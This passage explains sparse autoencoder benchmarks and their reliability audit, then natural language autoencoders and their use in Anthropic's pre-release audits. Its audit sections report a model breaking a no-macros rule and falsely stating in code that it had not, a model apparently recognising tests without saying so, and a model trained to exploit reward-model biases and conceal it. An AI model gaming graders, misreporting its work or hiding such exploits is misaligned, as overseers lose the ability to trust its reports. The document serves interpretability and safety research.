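- RAVEL tries to change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

David Chanin audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices within the test. From the standard deviation σ of the five scores, he calculated that two autoencoders' scores must differ by about 3.9σ for a single run of each to distinguish them.

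| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is nearly as large as the score itself. These figures exclude random variation from training the autoencoder, so the real uncertainty is larger. In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with a frozen decoder scored 0.03 lower than fully trained ones on probing with one feature. A single run of the original sparse probing test could not reliably detect a gap that small, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs.

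Chanin then scored four very different autoencoders repeatedly during training. With 500 features ablated, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Even with the standard 10 features ablated, SCR scores fell for two of the four. On simulated data with known true features, SCR scores with many features ablated tended to be higher for autoencoders that matched the true features less well. Chanin advises against using either test.

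Only 7 of the audit's 34 measures reliably separated four close Matryoshka variants. Four of these measure reconstruction, which is weak evidence of whether features are correct. The other three were sae-probes with one feature and with five features, and one of the RAVEL scores. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable test in the audit and attributes this to its larger number of datasets and more careful fitting of the probes.

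### What the audit does to published rankings

Different measures rank very different designs more consistently than similar ones. For the four very different autoencoders, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44, so the rankings broadly agreed. For the Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, so one measure's ranking was almost no guide to another's. Sparse probing with one feature even tended to rank the variants in the opposite order from sparse probing with ten features.

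Many papers on new designs rely on small differences of this second kind. If a paper reports that a modified penalty raised the sparse probing score by 0.02 in a single run, the audit gives no reason to believe the change helped. Later designs often build on the variant that scored best, so a lucky result can influence several papers. Matryoshka's lead in the original SAEBench comparison is also less certain. If SCR and TPP were both among the five measures it won, it led on only three of the remaining six.

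Even a reliable ranking of autoencoders would not show that the best one is useful. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 on their detection tasks. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Finding problems nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a concept that someone has already thought of. A dictionary can also find concepts that nobody has thought of, and its defenders see this as its main use. Someone must confirm each discovery without relying on the feature's description, and it counts in favour of the dictionary only if a simpler method would have missed it.

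Several findings about datasets pass the first test. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature that fires on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label in 25% of cases. Another feature could tell text written by ChatGPT from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but seemed to fire mainly on punctuation. This worked because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, as a count of the final characters showed. Smith and colleagues used their autoencoder probes to find similar formatting differences between their harmful and harmless requests, and then removed them from the data.

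The second test is harder to pass. An ordinary logistic regression trained on the CoLA labels also picked out mislabelled sentences. The logistic regression for ChatGPT text, when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, also responded most to punctuation. Smith and colleagues thought that, given more time, they could have found their formatting problems without a dictionary.

The CoLA feature's one advantage was that it agreed with the corrected labels on the mislabelled sentences considerably more often than the logistic regression did. This makes sense because the autoencoder learned its features without the faulty labels, while the logistic regression was trained to reproduce them.

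Findings that rest on a description alone are much less reliable. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its machine-written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed this feature, and trusting its description would have led to a false conclusion about what the model uses.

### Natural language autoencoders

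In May 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative method that doesn't use a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector x in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor gets only this text and outputs a vector x̂. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖², the same error as in a sparse autoencoder, but x is encoded as a text of at most about 500 tokens instead of a few active features. Gradients cannot pass through the text to the verbalizer because the text consists of discrete tokens, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement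 learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so both parts are first trained on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this stage the explained variance is 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

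They also edited descriptions and used the resulting change in x̂ to steer the model. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it cannot have worked simply by promoting the words of the answer. But the experiment depended on details of the prompt and did not work through Anthropic's public interface.

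The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not reduce the error rate. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for claims about what the model intends or believes, which they most want to verify.

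A sparse autoencoder has less room than a verbalizer to add information that isn't in the activations, because it computes each feature's strength from one weighted sum of them. When a verbalizer writes a sentence about a vector, nobody can tell which part of the vector led to that sentence, or whether the verbalizer inferred something the vector doesn't contain.

### Audits before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and the cases differ in how well other evidence supports them.

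Evidence from the training data supports the strongest case. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the data and found such examples.

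In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. To check this, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to trace how features contributed to the output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active on the question, and it contributed more to the output than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. This check depends on the descriptions of those two features, but it also estimates their effect on the answer.

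A third case has less support. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The descriptions mentioned misleading a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the descriptions alone for this transcript, and their steering experiment on rewards used a different model in an artificial setting.

The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. The descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in its answers. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. This supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often the model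 recognises a test. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe might work for the same purpose.

### A contest between the two methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared both kinds of autoencoder on a model with a known hidden problem. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on made-up research about the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The model learned to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent investigated the model and was counted as successful only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

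Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without any access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the contest. Their features correctly identified single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none represented the idea that connected those habits, and the agents missed the explanation.

In an earlier version of the contest, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the made-up research and failed with one trained on text without it. The first autoencoder may therefore have been mostly a complicated way to search its own training data. Plain search was also competitive in the new contest. Agents did well when they could search only the text from the model's first stage of training, which contained the made-up research, and adding a natural language autoencoder did not improve their results.

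The natural language autoencoder also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model trained on the made-up research. It worked when trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, but one trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. The result comes from a single model with a problem that researchers planted, so it is uncertain how well it would apply to problems that arise by accident.

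### How laboratories use sparse autoencoders now

Natural language autoencoders have not replaced sparse ones, partly because they need much more compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing one activation vector means generating about 500 tokens, so describing the vector at every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A sparse autoencoder needs little more than one matrix multiplication per vector and could run on far more text.

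Researchers at Anthropic read the descriptions to form hypotheses, then use features to trace computations and check whether independent evidence supports the descriptions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and introduces a variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected to keep using sparse autoencoders mainly to explore puzzling behaviour and find faults in datasets. Work continued after the team gave this research a lower priority, and the company released Gemma Scope 2 that December.
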